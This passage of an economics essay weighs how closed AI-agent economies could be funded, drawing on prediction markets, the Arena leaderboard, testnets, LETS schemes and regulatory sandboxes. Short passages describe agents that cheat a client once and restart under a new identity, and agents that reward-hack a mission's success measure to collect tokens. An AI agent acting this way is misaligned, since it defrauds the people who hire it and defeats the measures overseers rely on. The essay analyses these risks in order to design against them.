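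Lerner and Tirole also describe side effects that a sandbox would probably share. Programmers prefer projects that already have an audience, so a project can fail to attract anyone simply because nobody expects others to come. The wish to impress fellow programmers also gives them little reason to do work their peers rarely notice, such as writing manuals and helping ordinary users.

### Forecasting with play money

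Forecasting markets offer a fairly direct test of whether people work as well without money at stake, because some use real money and others use a play currency. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, 100 if a team wins and nothing if it loses, so a price of 65 implies a 65% chance of winning.

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money market, TradeSports, with a play-money market, NewsFutures, on 208 American football games in late 2003. NewsFutures gave its traders a free allowance of play money, and the richest traders could bid for a few monthly prizes worth a few hundred dollars. The researchers recorded the last price before noon on the day of each game. The price of the team that went on to lose, a simple measure of error, averaged 43.9 on TradeSports and 43.6 on NewsFutures, a difference far too small to be statistically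 significant.

The researchers suggest that two effects of using real money cancelled out. It gives traders a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives the most influence to whoever can afford the biggest bets. On NewsFutures, traders could get rich only by being right, and some had built up 20,000 times the starting allowance.

Football may be an easy case for play money, because the press covers every team and a trader can become well informed with little effort. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on questions other than sport.

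Later results from politics point the other way. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) compares Hypermind, a play-money market, with two real-money markets on four political surprises of 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote. Hypermind was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, although it was by far the smallest of the three. This result needs some caution because Servan-Schreiber runs Hypermind and the comparison covers only four events. Play money can produce good forecasts, but whether it does so as reliably as real money probably depends on how hard the relevant information is to find.

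Running a prediction market on reputation and small prizes is also cheap. Hypermind gives out $5,000 a year in prizes. If it has done so since it opened in 2014, it has spent about $60,000 on nearly a million trades, or about six cents a trade. Play-money markets can also attract as many traders as real-money ones. NewsFutures, which used play money, had about 11,000 active traders in 2003, while TradeSports, which used real money, had around 10,000. But the real-money markets also drew money from their traders. The average TradeSports football contract attracted $7,530 in trades, and Kalshi and Polymarket handled billions of dollars in bets during the 2026 World Cup.

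This is encouraging for an operator who wants a closed currency and needs only opinions. But traders in play-money markets already follow the subject, enjoy being right and spend little except time, and their trading produces a price as a by-product. A deployer has to build a working program deliberately and buy computing power by the hour. The play-money markets also weren't sealed, since the forecasts were public and successful traders could boast about their results.

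### Why AI companies enter a public ranking

AI companies compete for standing too, most visibly on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings. If one model has rating a and another has rating b, the chance that the first wins a vote between them, leaving ties aside, is

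1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6%.

The AI leaderboard Arena isn't a sandbox economy, because the models don't trade, but companies enter their models without being paid. A good rating is useful advertising. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena rankings when they launch models. The companies also learn what people ask for and which answers they like, since Arena shares conversations with companies whose unreleased models it tests.

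The notes to *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, make the much bigger claim that Google changed its market share "overnight" by testing an image model on Arena's site under the codename Nano Banana. The notes accompany an interview with Arena's chief executive and give no evidence that the site, rather than the model, caused the change.

In return, companies supply access to their models, including some that nobody else can use yet, but Arena seems to pay for much of the computing power. According to the podcast notes, Arena was spending most of the $100 million it had raised by late 2025 on running models for visitors. Roof and Drew write in The Information that a further $150 million would help it run models for customers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Reputation was enough to attract the companies, but Arena's investors have been covering costs that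 a sandbox operator would expect deployers to pay.

### Many entries, one published score

A company that cares about its ranking has a reason to enter many models and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that several companies were doing this on Arena. Meta had 27 private versions there in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. Arena published scores only for models that companies made public, so companies could hide their weaker results.

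This kind of selection inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-rated copy's rating will be about 20 points too high. Real versions differ, so the company will also learn something about which is better.

Frequent entrants also get more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download had together received less than a third. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena and would benefit from a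 change in the rules.

Arena disputed much of this. It said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. By its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the advantage fades as new votes come in. It also pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the training experiment doesn't show how human voters would respond.

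Fresh votes correct a lucky score, as Arena says, but they don't correct the score of a model that its developer has tuned to please voters, because new voters will like it for the same reasons as the old ones. Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was such a model. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

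The operators don't regard tuning for voters as a fault in itself. They told The Decoder that if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable for a chatbot, but a business that needs an agent to handle its accounts may have little use for the one whose answers voters like most.

Companies can still choose among private results. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets them test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version before its rating stabilizes. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

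Arena has tightened other rules. It marks the rating of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A company that offers early access to a model through Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that it retired 205 of the 243 models they examined without announcing it.

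### What AITRAP's credits rewarded

AITRAP, an online arena that opened in October 2026, comes closer to an agent economy. Its 22 agents, each running on a different language model, add pieces of reasoning to shared problems and build on each other's additions. They earn credits for this, pay tax on their earnings and appear in a public ranking. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports that they made about 96,000 contributions in nine days.

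Lei and Lei report that an agent earned 100 credits for extending a chain of reasoning, 50 for reworking one, and 40 for starting a branch or merging chains. About 73% of contributions in a sample extended a chain, the activity that earned the most credits. The credits may not fully explain this pattern, because until 21 October the platform's software also instructed exploring agents to prefer extending chains.

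Making many contributions wasn't enough to earn a high score. One agent made 3,533 contributions and scored 178, while another made eight and scored 7,782, probably because other agents kept building on those eight. The high score could be a fair reward for a good idea, or it could be a reward for arriving early, since agents that earn credits by extending chains need existing chains to build on.

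The four leading agents' share of the total score fell from 97.2% on 19 October to 49.4% six days later, though the top ten still held more than 92%. The platform changed both the tax and the rewards between those dates, and Lei and Lei don't claim to know which change mattered.

The platform also gave smaller rewards than it had announced. It had promised a tenfold reward for continuing a chain already at least four steps deep. The code typically gave 2.85 times the basic reward, and only if the contribution met four conditions. Because of one of these conditions, an agent that extended its own contribution cancelled the bonus for every agent that came later. A deployer who works for credits has to trust the operator to award them as promised, much as a deployer who hopes to export has to trust that the exit will stay open.

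Lei Zhenbing, the paper's first author, created AITRAP. He writes that he operates none of the 22 agents, but also describes making three test contributions through one of them. The paper doesn't report what it cost to run the agents or what their owners gained. It also gives little evidence about the quality of the contributions. The platform's system for disputing claims produced about 54 outcomes, of which about 50 were bulk withdrawals. The 96,000 contributions show that a credit system can accompany a lot of activity, but not that anyone outside the platform would have wanted the results.

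### Starting again under a new name

A good reputation is worth little to buyers if a bad one is easy to shed. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat an agent's reputation as a kind of capital. High ratings attract business, and a long record makes those ratings more convincing. The agent can go on working honestly, or it can cheat once, keep what it takes and start again with a poor record or a new identity. In simplified form, cheating pays if

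gain from cheating > earnings lost while rebuilding + cost of starting again + any deposit forfeited

Suppose an established agent earns $100 a week more than a newcomer, and an agent that starts again under a new identity closes this gap steadily over ten weeks. Starting again costs it about $500 in lost earnings. If a new identity costs $20 and a client has entrusted the agent with $2,000, the agent makes more money by cheating. If closing the gap took a year, the lost earnings would be about $2,600 and the agent would do better by staying honest. A better reputation also attracts clients with larger sums to steal, so it doesn't always make an agent safer to hire.

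New identities are easy to create in blockchain markets. Gatta and colleagues discuss ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that gives agents a public identity and a public record of feedback. Whoever controls an agent may still be able to abandon its identity and create another without revealing who they are. Gatta and colleagues therefore consider requiring a deposit that a cheating agent would lose. In the ten-week example, the deposit would have to exceed $1,480. They warn that deposits also raise the cost of honest work.

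If the $2,000 is in tokens that can't leave the economy, a deployer gains little by stealing it. Only the reputation has value outside, so a dishonest deployer would try to fake that instead. It could enter 50 agents and have them praise each other, or let all 50 trade and advertise only the luckiest. Arena's private tests allow something similar to the second trick, because a company can test each version under its own anonymous label and drop the failures without harming its name.

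The operator could tie every agent to a verified deployer and publish every agent's results. Large AI companies could probably accept this, since they already have reputations to protect. A small deployer might find verification expensive, and a single bad result could hurt it more than the sandbox was likely to help.

### How much computing power standing attracts

Earning a score takes very little computing power. Arena needs at least 1,000 votes to rate a model. If each answer cost two cents, collecting 3,000 votes on each of Meta's 27 versions would have cost about $1,600. Companies may spend far more on improving a model before they enter it, but they do that work in their own data centres. A sandbox that offered only reputation might prompt a lot of work, but almost all of it would happen outside the sandbox.

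Companies do pay Arena, but for private information rather than rank. According to the podcast notes, companies can't pay to put a model on the public ranking or take it off. They can buy a detailed evaluation, which includes samples of the feedback behind it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Next Web reports that these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026. That is about $25 million a quarter from all customers, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic alone spends on computing.

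An audience is also hard to build. The Next Web reports that Yupp, the only other start-up with a crowdsourced ranking of AI models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. This fits Lerner and Tirole's point that people who want to be noticed go where others are already looking. A new sandbox would have to become well known before it could reward anyone with reputation, and becoming well known would be harder if outsiders could see only its scores.

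If a reputation ranking succeeded, companies would probably enter and try hard at whatever it measured, but they would have much less reason to do ordinary work in bulk. Once an agent has shown in 1,000 bookings that it negotiates well, another 9,000 would add to the deployer's computing bill but hardly improve its reputation, just as learning levelled off in the earlier model of a firm's spending. The deployer might also enter an agent that was tuned for the ranking and that no customer could hire.

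An operator can partly correct for this by choosing what to score. It could rank agents on the routine jobs they complete over a year instead of on their best week. It could also admit only agents that outside customers can also use, as Arena's public ranking already does with models. A year of routine work would cost a deployer more than a brief display, so the ranking would have to bring in enough outside business to cover a year's computing bill.

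## Who pays for a closed economy that earns nothing?

A charity, a government or the operator could cover a closed economy's permanent deficit without seeking a profit, for as long as the money lasted. Sponsors have done something similar for markets and small societies whose money was supposed to be worthless elsewhere. Those cases give some idea of what a subsidy can achieve and when sponsors stop paying.

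### Coins that should have no price

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of accounts and programs that many computers keep in agreement. Because a faulty program on the main network can lose people real money, developers first try their programs on a test network, a separate blockchain with the same rules. Using a test network requires a small fee in its own version of ether, Ethereum's currency. According to *Networks*, a guide on Ethereum's official website, test ether is supposed to have no real value. Most people get it free from faucets, websites that send coins to any address a visitor enters.

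A test network is fairly similar to an economy with a closed currency. Programs can trade, lend and borrow on it, but nobody is supposed to profit.

Somebody still has to run the computers. On Ethereum's main network, validators do this. They lock up ether as a deposit, check transactions and earn more ether in return. Validators on a test network earn only test coins. The Ethereum Foundation's *Goerli Long Term Support Update* (2023) says community members ran the validators of one such network, Goerli, "altruistically".

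Altruism probably wasn't the only motive. The same announcement says that most of Goerli's stake belonged to testing teams and to the teams that write Ethereum's software, who need somewhere to try new versions before millions of dollars depend on them. The teams also planned to use Goerli's shutdown to test how a network copes when many validators leave or are penalized at once.

The plan for a later network, Hoodi, shows a similar mix of sponsors. The Ethereum Foundation's planning note *Hoodi testnet* assigned 33% of the validators to the testing team ethpandaops and split the rest among 11 software teams and five staking operators, companies that run validators as a business. A rehearsal that prevents one expensive mistake on the main network can easily be worth the price of a few servers to a staking operator. Google Cloud and several smaller companies give away test ether, presumably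 because they sell other services to the developers who collect it.

These sponsors don't need the coins to be worth anything, because they can use the tested software and what they have learned on the main network. If neither could leave the test network, only altruists would still support it.

### What happened when Goerli's coins ran short

Goerli's designers had limited its supply of coins to imitate the main network. By early 2023, DL News reports, applications had locked up around 80% of the coins, and developers were struggling to get enough from faucets. In February LayerZero, a company that builds links between blockchains, opened a market where people could swap real ether for Goerli ether, saying it wanted to make developers' lives easier.

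The price of Goerli's coins rose from 7 cents on a Friday to more than $1.60 over the weekend, according to CoinDesk's *Start of the End?* (2023), and at the peak the coins were together worth up to $15 million. A validator has to deposit 32 coins, so the cost of setting one up for a test rose from about $2 to about $51. Mudit Gupta, a well-known developer, guessed that "maybe 0.1%" of the buying was for actual use. Speculators also created digital collectibles on Goerli and a joke currency called goerli inu.

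The Block (2023) reported that developers worried testing would become expensive. ChainSafe, the company that first proposed Goerli, had opposed the market from the start. In ChainSafe's response to the dispute, *Ethereum Testnets, Goerli ETH, and a Way Forward*, Adams wrote that "testing ought to be free." LayerZero's chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, disagreed in a debate hosted by the podcast Unchained. He thought that a test network open to everyone could not keep its coins free.

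*Testnet workgroup*, a discussion among Ethereum developers, supports Pellegrino's point. One participant attributed some of the demand for Goerli ether to projects that let people move it to a connected network and make collectibles with it. The participant concluded that the coin of any long-running test network for applications would always have some value.

An operator who declares a currency closed therefore can't be sure it will stay closed. If the coins are scarce and useful inside the economy, outsiders may offer money for them. But a market price may not bring productive investment. By Gupta's estimate, nearly all the buyers were betting on the price, and they made Goerli more expensive for the people it was built for.

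An unlimited supply of coins is a simple defence against hoarding. DL News notes that users of Sepolia, a newer test network, could create as many coins as they liked. Ephemery, another test network, wipes its whole record every 28 days, so hoarding its coins is pointless. Both solutions would cause trouble in an agent economy, because a holidaymaker's assistant wouldn't give up a flat in exchange for tokens that are unlimited or about to vanish.

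Goerli also shows how quickly unpaid support can end. The Ethereum Foundation had said that teams would begin withdrawing their validators a month after a major upgrade reached the main network. The upgrade arrived on 13 March 2024, so withdrawals were due to begin on 13 April, but nearly all of the validators had shut down by 18 March.

In September 2026, Ethereum's software teams maintained two public test networks, Sepolia for applications and Hoodi for validators and network upgrades. Hoodi opened in March 2025 to replace Holesky, where validators were taking too long to leave for anyone to test the whole exit process in a reasonable time. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) announced Holesky's shutdown in September 2025.

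Sepolia will probably close too. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) had expected it to end in September 2026 and Hoodi to end two years later. In *Sepolia testnet replacement & sunsetting*, developers discuss launching a successor by early 2027 and closing Sepolia around the middle of that year, because its growing record will soon make it too expensive to run. Sponsors accept the deficit partly because they can start again whenever the deficit grows, but a firm would hesitate to build a business in an economy that its operator expects to delete.

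### A world that few people wanted to visit

Edward Castronova of Indiana University, who studies the economies of online games, wanted to use a virtual world as a laboratory. He could run two copies of the same society, change one rule in one copy and see what thousands of players did differently. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, gave him a grant to build Arden, a world based on Shakespeare. GameSpot's *Shakespeare goes digital*, published before the official announcement, put the grant at $240,000, while later reports say $250,000.

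That was a lot for a humanities project but very little for an online game. Slashdot's *Academic Games Are No Fun* (2007) compares it with the roughly $75 million needed for a game on the scale of World of Warcraft, 300 times as much.

Castronova said of Arden, "It's no fun," and explained that people won't play without puzzles and monsters. Arden did have monsters, but they were "out in the woods somewhere" and not part of the main game, as he admits in the release announcement quoted by Stuart (2007) in *Arden I Shakespeare virtual world launches with frank assessment of its merits*. In a comment reproduced by Koster in *More academics should try being practitioners*, he regrets that the Shakespeare theme took resources away from making the game enjoyable, and he invites people who want the full Shakespearean world to find the $50 million it would cost. The MacArthur Foundation did not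 renew its grant.

The grant had paid for a place to run experiments, but it couldn't give players a reason to spend time there. Castronova's team then built a smaller game with more fighting, set in a burning London during the reign of Richard III. They used it to test the law of demand, which says that people buy less of something when its price rises and nothing else changes.

*A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World* (Castronova, Bell and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with two copies of the game that were identical except for one price. A potion that heals light wounds cost 15 gold pieces in one copy and 30 in the other. The researchers assigned 43 students to the copies by the last digit of their Social Security numbers and ran both for about a month. None of the students knew there was a second copy.

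| | Cheaper potions | Dearer potions |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 21 |
| Price in gold | 15 | 30 |
| Potions bought | 597 | 324 |
| Potions per student | 27.14 | 15.43 |

Doubling the price reduced potion purchases per student by 43.1%. Dividing the percentage change in quantity by the percentage change in price gives an elasticity of −0.431, which is in the normal range for ordinary goods. Students facing the higher price spent about 14% more gold on potions, as people often do when something they need becomes more expensive.

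The result is modest. The software couldn't record who bought each potion, so the team couldn't run a full test of statistical significance, although the difference would be significant under reasonable assumptions. Most of the students were young men in video game classes. The team had also spent months trying to build an auction system that would record players' trades. It gave up because it couldn't make one reliable within the 15 months of the grant, so the sponsor's deadline determined which question the team could use the economy to study.

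The students also received course credit for playing and filling out a survey, which gave them a reason to play besides the monsters. The smaller Arden solved its recruitment problem by offering participants a reward that counted outside the game.

AI agents don't get bored, so a researcher can fill a market with them without having to entertain them. An H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in October 2026, and at that price $250,000 would rent about ten chips for a year. That is plenty for a research market like the simulated Nepalese town, whose computing cost about $11,000. But a sponsor who wants other firms to bring their best agents faces Castronova's problem again, because those firms can use the same agents to serve paying customers. The sponsor would have to keep matching what the firms give up for as long as it wanted them to stay.

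### Sandboxes with real customers

Regulatory sandboxes sound like the most encouraging precedent, because private investors invest in firms that enter them. In a sandbox, a firm tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, usually with limits on how many customers it can serve. The UK opened the first for financial technology companies.

*Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and their co-authors, compared the change in how much money firms raised after entering the British scheme with the change at firms that didn't enter. It found that entrants raised 15% more capital afterwards and that their probability of raising any rose by 50%, which would take a firm with a 10% chance to 15%.

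A regulator chooses which firms to admit, so it might pick firms that investors would have liked anyway. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing early entrants with firms that were still waiting, and the results were similar.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a second version of the working paper, attributes the effect to investors learning more about the firms and to the firms facing lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty about the rules. Some details fit this explanation well. The share of foreign investors rose after entry, according to the researchers' VoxEU column, and first-time investors also became more common, according to the BIS's summary. Both groups are likely to know less about a firm at first. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, probably because they needed the regulator's guidance less.

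None of this would work if the sandbox were fully sealed. Suppose a start-up has an app that moves people's savings to whichever bank pays the most interest. In the sandbox, it can offer the app to a few thousand real savers, who earn real interest and may pay a real fee. If the trial goes well, the start-up can seek full authorisation and sell to everyone. Its investors are paying for a share of that later market. If the start-up could serve only simulated savers and had to leave its app behind at the end, the regulator's approval would be worth nothing to those investors.

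The funding result therefore supports supervision that firms can eventually leave, but it provides little evidence about isolation, though both are called "sandboxes". The 15% also measures the increase in the firms' funding, not their spending on the trial itself, which may have been small.

Sandboxes for AI seem to be following the financial model. Tomašev and colleagues note that early proposals have been both intentional and permeable. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes, originally by August 2026, where companies can develop and test AI systems under supervision before putting them on the market. A company might well join one to get its product approved sooner, so participation in these sandboxes would be a poor guide to how many firms would enter an economy with no market afterwards.

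### Paying agents to pursue a public goal

Tomašev and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of public money. In a "mission economy", a government or international body chooses a goal, such as fighting a pandemic or reducing plastic pollution, and designs a market that rewards agents for contributing to it. The idea builds on work by the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should shape markets around large public missions. Tomašev and colleagues think agents may be easier to coordinate than people, because agents behave more predictably and software can check their work and pay them automatically.

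Suppose a health ministry wants a new antibiotic. It issues tokens to agents that search the literature, propose molecules or run simulations, and the agents can use the tokens to pay each other for help. The ministry also pays the firms behind the agents ordinary money for their computing, so the currency can stay closed and no firm has to sell anything.

The small model of a firm's spending shows what such a subsidy would do. If the firm can export nothing but receives s dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, it spends

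c = ln(6.6 / (1.2 − s)) / 2.2

This is the earlier formula with the subsidy in place of the expected income from exports. A subsidy of 80 cents raises spending from $0.77 million to $1.27 million, the same increase as letting out half the output. The ministry pays $1.02 million but gets only half a million dollars' worth of extra computing, because it also subsidises work the firm would have done anyway. The firm expands without limit only if the subsidy exceeds $1.20.

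So public money can replace profit for the firm, but the ministry has to consider what it gets in return. At the margin, it pays $1.20 for computing that produces output worth $1.60 outside. It gains $0.40 if all the output gets out and loses the full $1.20 if none does. To break even, it needs at least 0.75 of the output to reach the public. The firm faced the same threshold before the subsidy shifted it to the taxpayer.

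Unlike a firm, a government can count benefits that nobody could charge for. An antibiotic that stops an outbreak, for example, also protects people who never take it. If the public valued the output at $6 per dollar of computing, releasing a fifth of it would be enough to justify the spending. Such missions could therefore justify a much tighter boundary than commercial work could, as long as the released fifth included the antibiotic.

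If the ministry pays for computing, a firm can collect the money for running agents that achieve nothing. The ministry would rather pay for results, but then it has to check them. A simulation can identify a molecule that might work, but only a laboratory can show that it kills bacteria and doesn't harm patients. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that scientific experiments need materials, energy and sometimes human subjects. All of these are outside a digital market, so the molecule has to be tested outside that market before the ministry can tell whether it is worth paying for.

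They also warn of reward hacking, which is already a problem for buyers of training environments. Disappointed customers in an ordinary market eventually stop buying, but in a mission economy with no customers, the only check is the ministry's own measure of success. Agents that have learned to satisfy that measure could go on collecting tokens for years.

Choosing the measure is hard even when people do the work. Tomašev and colleagues concede that mission-oriented policies haven't yet succeeded in many of the areas where people have proposed them. They cite Kirchherr and colleagues, who argue that such policies tend to treat a contested goal as obviously right, rely on top-down control, involve too few of the people affected, favour particular industries or technologies in advance, and cause unintended harm. For example, a ministry that rewards agents for antibiotic molecules has already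 decided against vaccines and better hospital hygiene, which might save more lives.

Tomašev and colleagues reply that a mission economy should judge outcomes rather than commit to a solution in advance. That is sensible, but the relevant outcome here is fewer deaths from infection, which a ministry can count only in hospitals.

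## How much must be let out before firms invest, and what does it risk?

A closed economy runs only as long as a sponsor keeps paying for it. If an operator wants firms to pay instead, it has to let something out. Finished work is a natural first choice, because agents can hand it over while all their money stays inside. Researchers, most of them at Harvard and MIT, have built a small economy of this kind, and Google once ran one for its own engineers.

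### Agents that bid for the next step

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, describe groups of AI agents that solve problems together without a manager to assign the work. The agents in a group all run on the same language model and differ mainly in their instructions. One might plan, for example, while another calculates and a third checks. A problem passes through the group like this:

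1. Each agent looks at the work so far and decides whether it has something to contribute.
2. Among the agents that do, the one with the highest bid takes the next step.
3. It pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step. The first agent pays the house.
4. When the problem is finished, the last agent to act collects a reward that depends on the result.
5. Agents pay rent from time to time, and an agent that runs out of money has to leave. The system replaces it with a corrected version or with a variation on one of the richest agents.

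Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5, the solver pays 5 and receives 8, and the checker pays 8 and receives 10, so all three make a profit. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8 and the other two keep their gains. But a checker that keeps paying 8 for bad work soon goes bankrupt. The solver then has no buyer at that price, so the penalty for bad work moves backwards one agent at a time.

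The three agents together gain 8, the reward of 10 minus the 2 that went to the house. As in Zhang and Shang's closed worlds, new money comes only from the researchers. The agents' solution leaves the economy, though their money buys nothing outside it. Once a group had finished training, the researchers stopped the payments and used only the fixed bids to decide which agent acted.

On a standard set of maths problems, a group of agents built on the small Llama 3.1 model solved 15.9% before training and 57.0% afterwards in its best run. Across all runs, the trained group averaged 43.9%. A single agent on the same model, free to attempt the whole problem at any length, solved 51.9%, so anyone who trained just one group could expect it to do worse than the single agent.

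The results were better on questions about company finances, where the group averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent, although each of its original members could use only one of four research tools. The group's average fell to 48.0% without the auction and to 26.0% when the researchers stopped replacing failed agents with corrected ones, so replacing failed agents seems to have mattered more than bidding.

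*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports groups of only 10 to 17 agents so far, and the team still plans to compare them with single models on equal computing budgets. That comparison matters to an investor because a group that calls its model many times for each answer may cost more than the improvement is worth.

The closed currency caused no trouble because the researchers owned every agent. They got the answer whichever agent earned the money, so their export share was 1.

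### Budget dollars at Google

Google tried something similar with people. Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009) report in *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* that the company gave its engineering teams "budget dollars" and let them trade processors, memory and disk space in its data centres. Google held six auctions over several months, with around 100 bidders.

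Each team stated which bundles of resources it would accept and the most it would pay. Software then set a starting price for each resource, worked out how much the teams would want at those prices, raised the price of anything in short supply, and repeated this until no shortage remained. Google set higher starting prices in crowded data centres to encourage teams to leave them.

Some large teams at Google sold their space in crowded places at high prices and moved to emptier ones. Others paid a large premium to stay, since moving their software would have taken engineers' time. Bidders also learned quickly. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price fell from 0.9% to 0.1%. A few teams found ways to profit from price differences between auctions. Google then redesigned its budgeting, partly to discourage hoarding.

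So people will trade seriously in money they can't withdraw if it buys something they need for their work. Even so, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that researchers returned to the idea of such markets every few years, but it hadn't caught on in practice. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* gives one possible reason. In two auction systems for shared research computers, some users couldn't or wouldn't accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the designers let them buy immediately at a higher price. Deployers in the earlier model had a similar reason to value a dependable exit.

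### Credits that couldn't pay the phone bill

Google paid for the electricity whichever of its teams won, but in a shared sandbox economy each deployer would have its own bills. British local exchange trading schemes (LETS) are an example of what can happen then.

Members of a local exchange trading scheme (LETS) bought and sold goods and services for credits that existed only in the scheme's accounts. *LETS get real* (Aldridge and Patterson, 2002) describes one in Hounslow, west London, which named its credits cranes, after a local river. A member who had a tree cut down went into debit, and the person who cut it down could spend the credits on a haircut from another member. The work reached people's homes, but nobody could exchange cranes for pounds.

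The number of schemes rose from five in 1992 to 303 in a 1999 national survey, with about 21,800 members. The schemes' turnover was only about £1.4 million a year, or £64.50 per member, and this counts each trade twice, as both spending and income. More than half of Hounslow's members never traded in 30 months.

These figures don't separate businesses from households, but even if businesses had made every sale, they would have sold only about £2,300 worth of goods and services per scheme in a year.

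Tax was one obstacle. Squall Magazine's *Necessity Still Breeds Ingenuity* explains that a trader registered for VAT, a sales tax, had to pay 17.5% of its takings in cash, even if its customers paid entirely in credits. A plumber who did £1,000 of work for credits would have owed £175 in pounds and needed more pounds for pipes. Pearce and Wadhams found that home repair was the only kind of work for which members' demand greatly exceeded supply. Yet LETS accounted for just 12p of every £1,000 the country spent on DIY.

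Households had the same difficulty. They needed pounds for food and rent, and some members couldn't afford the phone calls needed to arrange a trade. Several sold things and then found nothing they wanted to buy. One concluded that "LETS means nothing" because the children's Christmas presents had to come from a chain store.

The scheme's most active member was a voluntary group that ran a lunch club and three groups for women and mothers. It paid in cranes for rooms, a nursery nurse and a cook. Few employers would have considered the cook because he couldn't read recipes. He spent his cranes on lifts and haircuts. But the organiser needed a wage in pounds, and the health authority provided it. The organiser's job ended in early 1997, and the lunch club and all three groups closed shortly afterwards.

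*Trading places* (Aldridge, Patterson and Tooke, 2003) compares Hounslow with Stroud, a fairly affluent market town where local environmentalists had started a scheme in 1990. Turnover per member in Stroud was about six times the national average, but only 394 credits a year. Credits seem to have worked best for people who could already pay their other bills.

AI agents would avoid some of these problems, because they can search a directory in seconds and don't feel embarrassed about a debit. But LETS members mostly contributed their own time, whereas a deployer has to buy computing power before its agent can work. If the agent earns 100 tokens by working for others, the deployer benefits only from the tokens it can spend on work it needs. If the deployer finds a use for 60 of them, its export share is 0.6, even though the operator lets every piece of work out.

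### Five partial openings

An operator could let out some money as well as work, or attach conditions to either. In the earlier model, a firm expands without limit once its export share, multiplied by the chance that the exit stays open, exceeds 0.75. Conditions on the exit can change both the export share and that chance.

Under reviewed release, a person checks each piece of work before it leaves. If reviewers reject a tenth of the work by value, the export share is 0.9, well above the threshold. Counting rejections can be misleading, though, because reviewers might approve 95% of the pieces but hold back a few novel designs that make up half the value, leaving an export share of 0.5. Publishing the criteria in advance would at least let firms predict what will pass.

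Review also costs money. In the model, a dollar spent on computing produces output worth $1.60. If a tenth of that fails review, and reviewing costs 15 cents for each dollar of output, the firm is left with $1.20. This only just covers the cost of the computing and the profit the firm could have earned elsewhere, so it has no reason to expand.

Under **capped conversion**, the operator limits how much each firm can change into ordinary money. A firm with a cap of $8 million a year would spend $5 million on computing, enough to produce $8 million of output, and then stop. It would stop at the same point if reviewers had time to clear only $8 million worth of its work.

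A low cap on withdrawals may attract no extra investment. The firm in the model already spends $0.77 million to learn, which produces output worth $1.24 million. With a cap of $1 million, it would withdraw the full amount and spend no more than before. A cap that all firms share also damages confidence. If firms hold $200 million in tokens and only $100 million can leave each year, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, like depositors in a bank run.

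**Taxing conversion** lowers the export share directly. The firm will expand under any tax below 25% if the exit is certain to stay open, but a one-in-five chance that the exit will close lowers that limit to about 6%.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues also propose taxes inside the market. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive data would pay for the trouble this caused other agents, and a tiny tax on every transaction between agents might deter spam. Transaction taxes can add up when agents subcontract. If the full value of a job passes through ten payments taxed at 1% each, the taxes take almost 10% of it before it reaches the exit.

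**Delaying the release of work** gives overseers time to notice a fault. A firm that could earn 15% a year elsewhere would accept a delay of about two years for work that kept its value. If the work lost half its value every six months, as some software might, the firm would accept only about ten weeks. For the holiday flat, even a day could be too long. A longer delay also gives the operator more time to change the rules.

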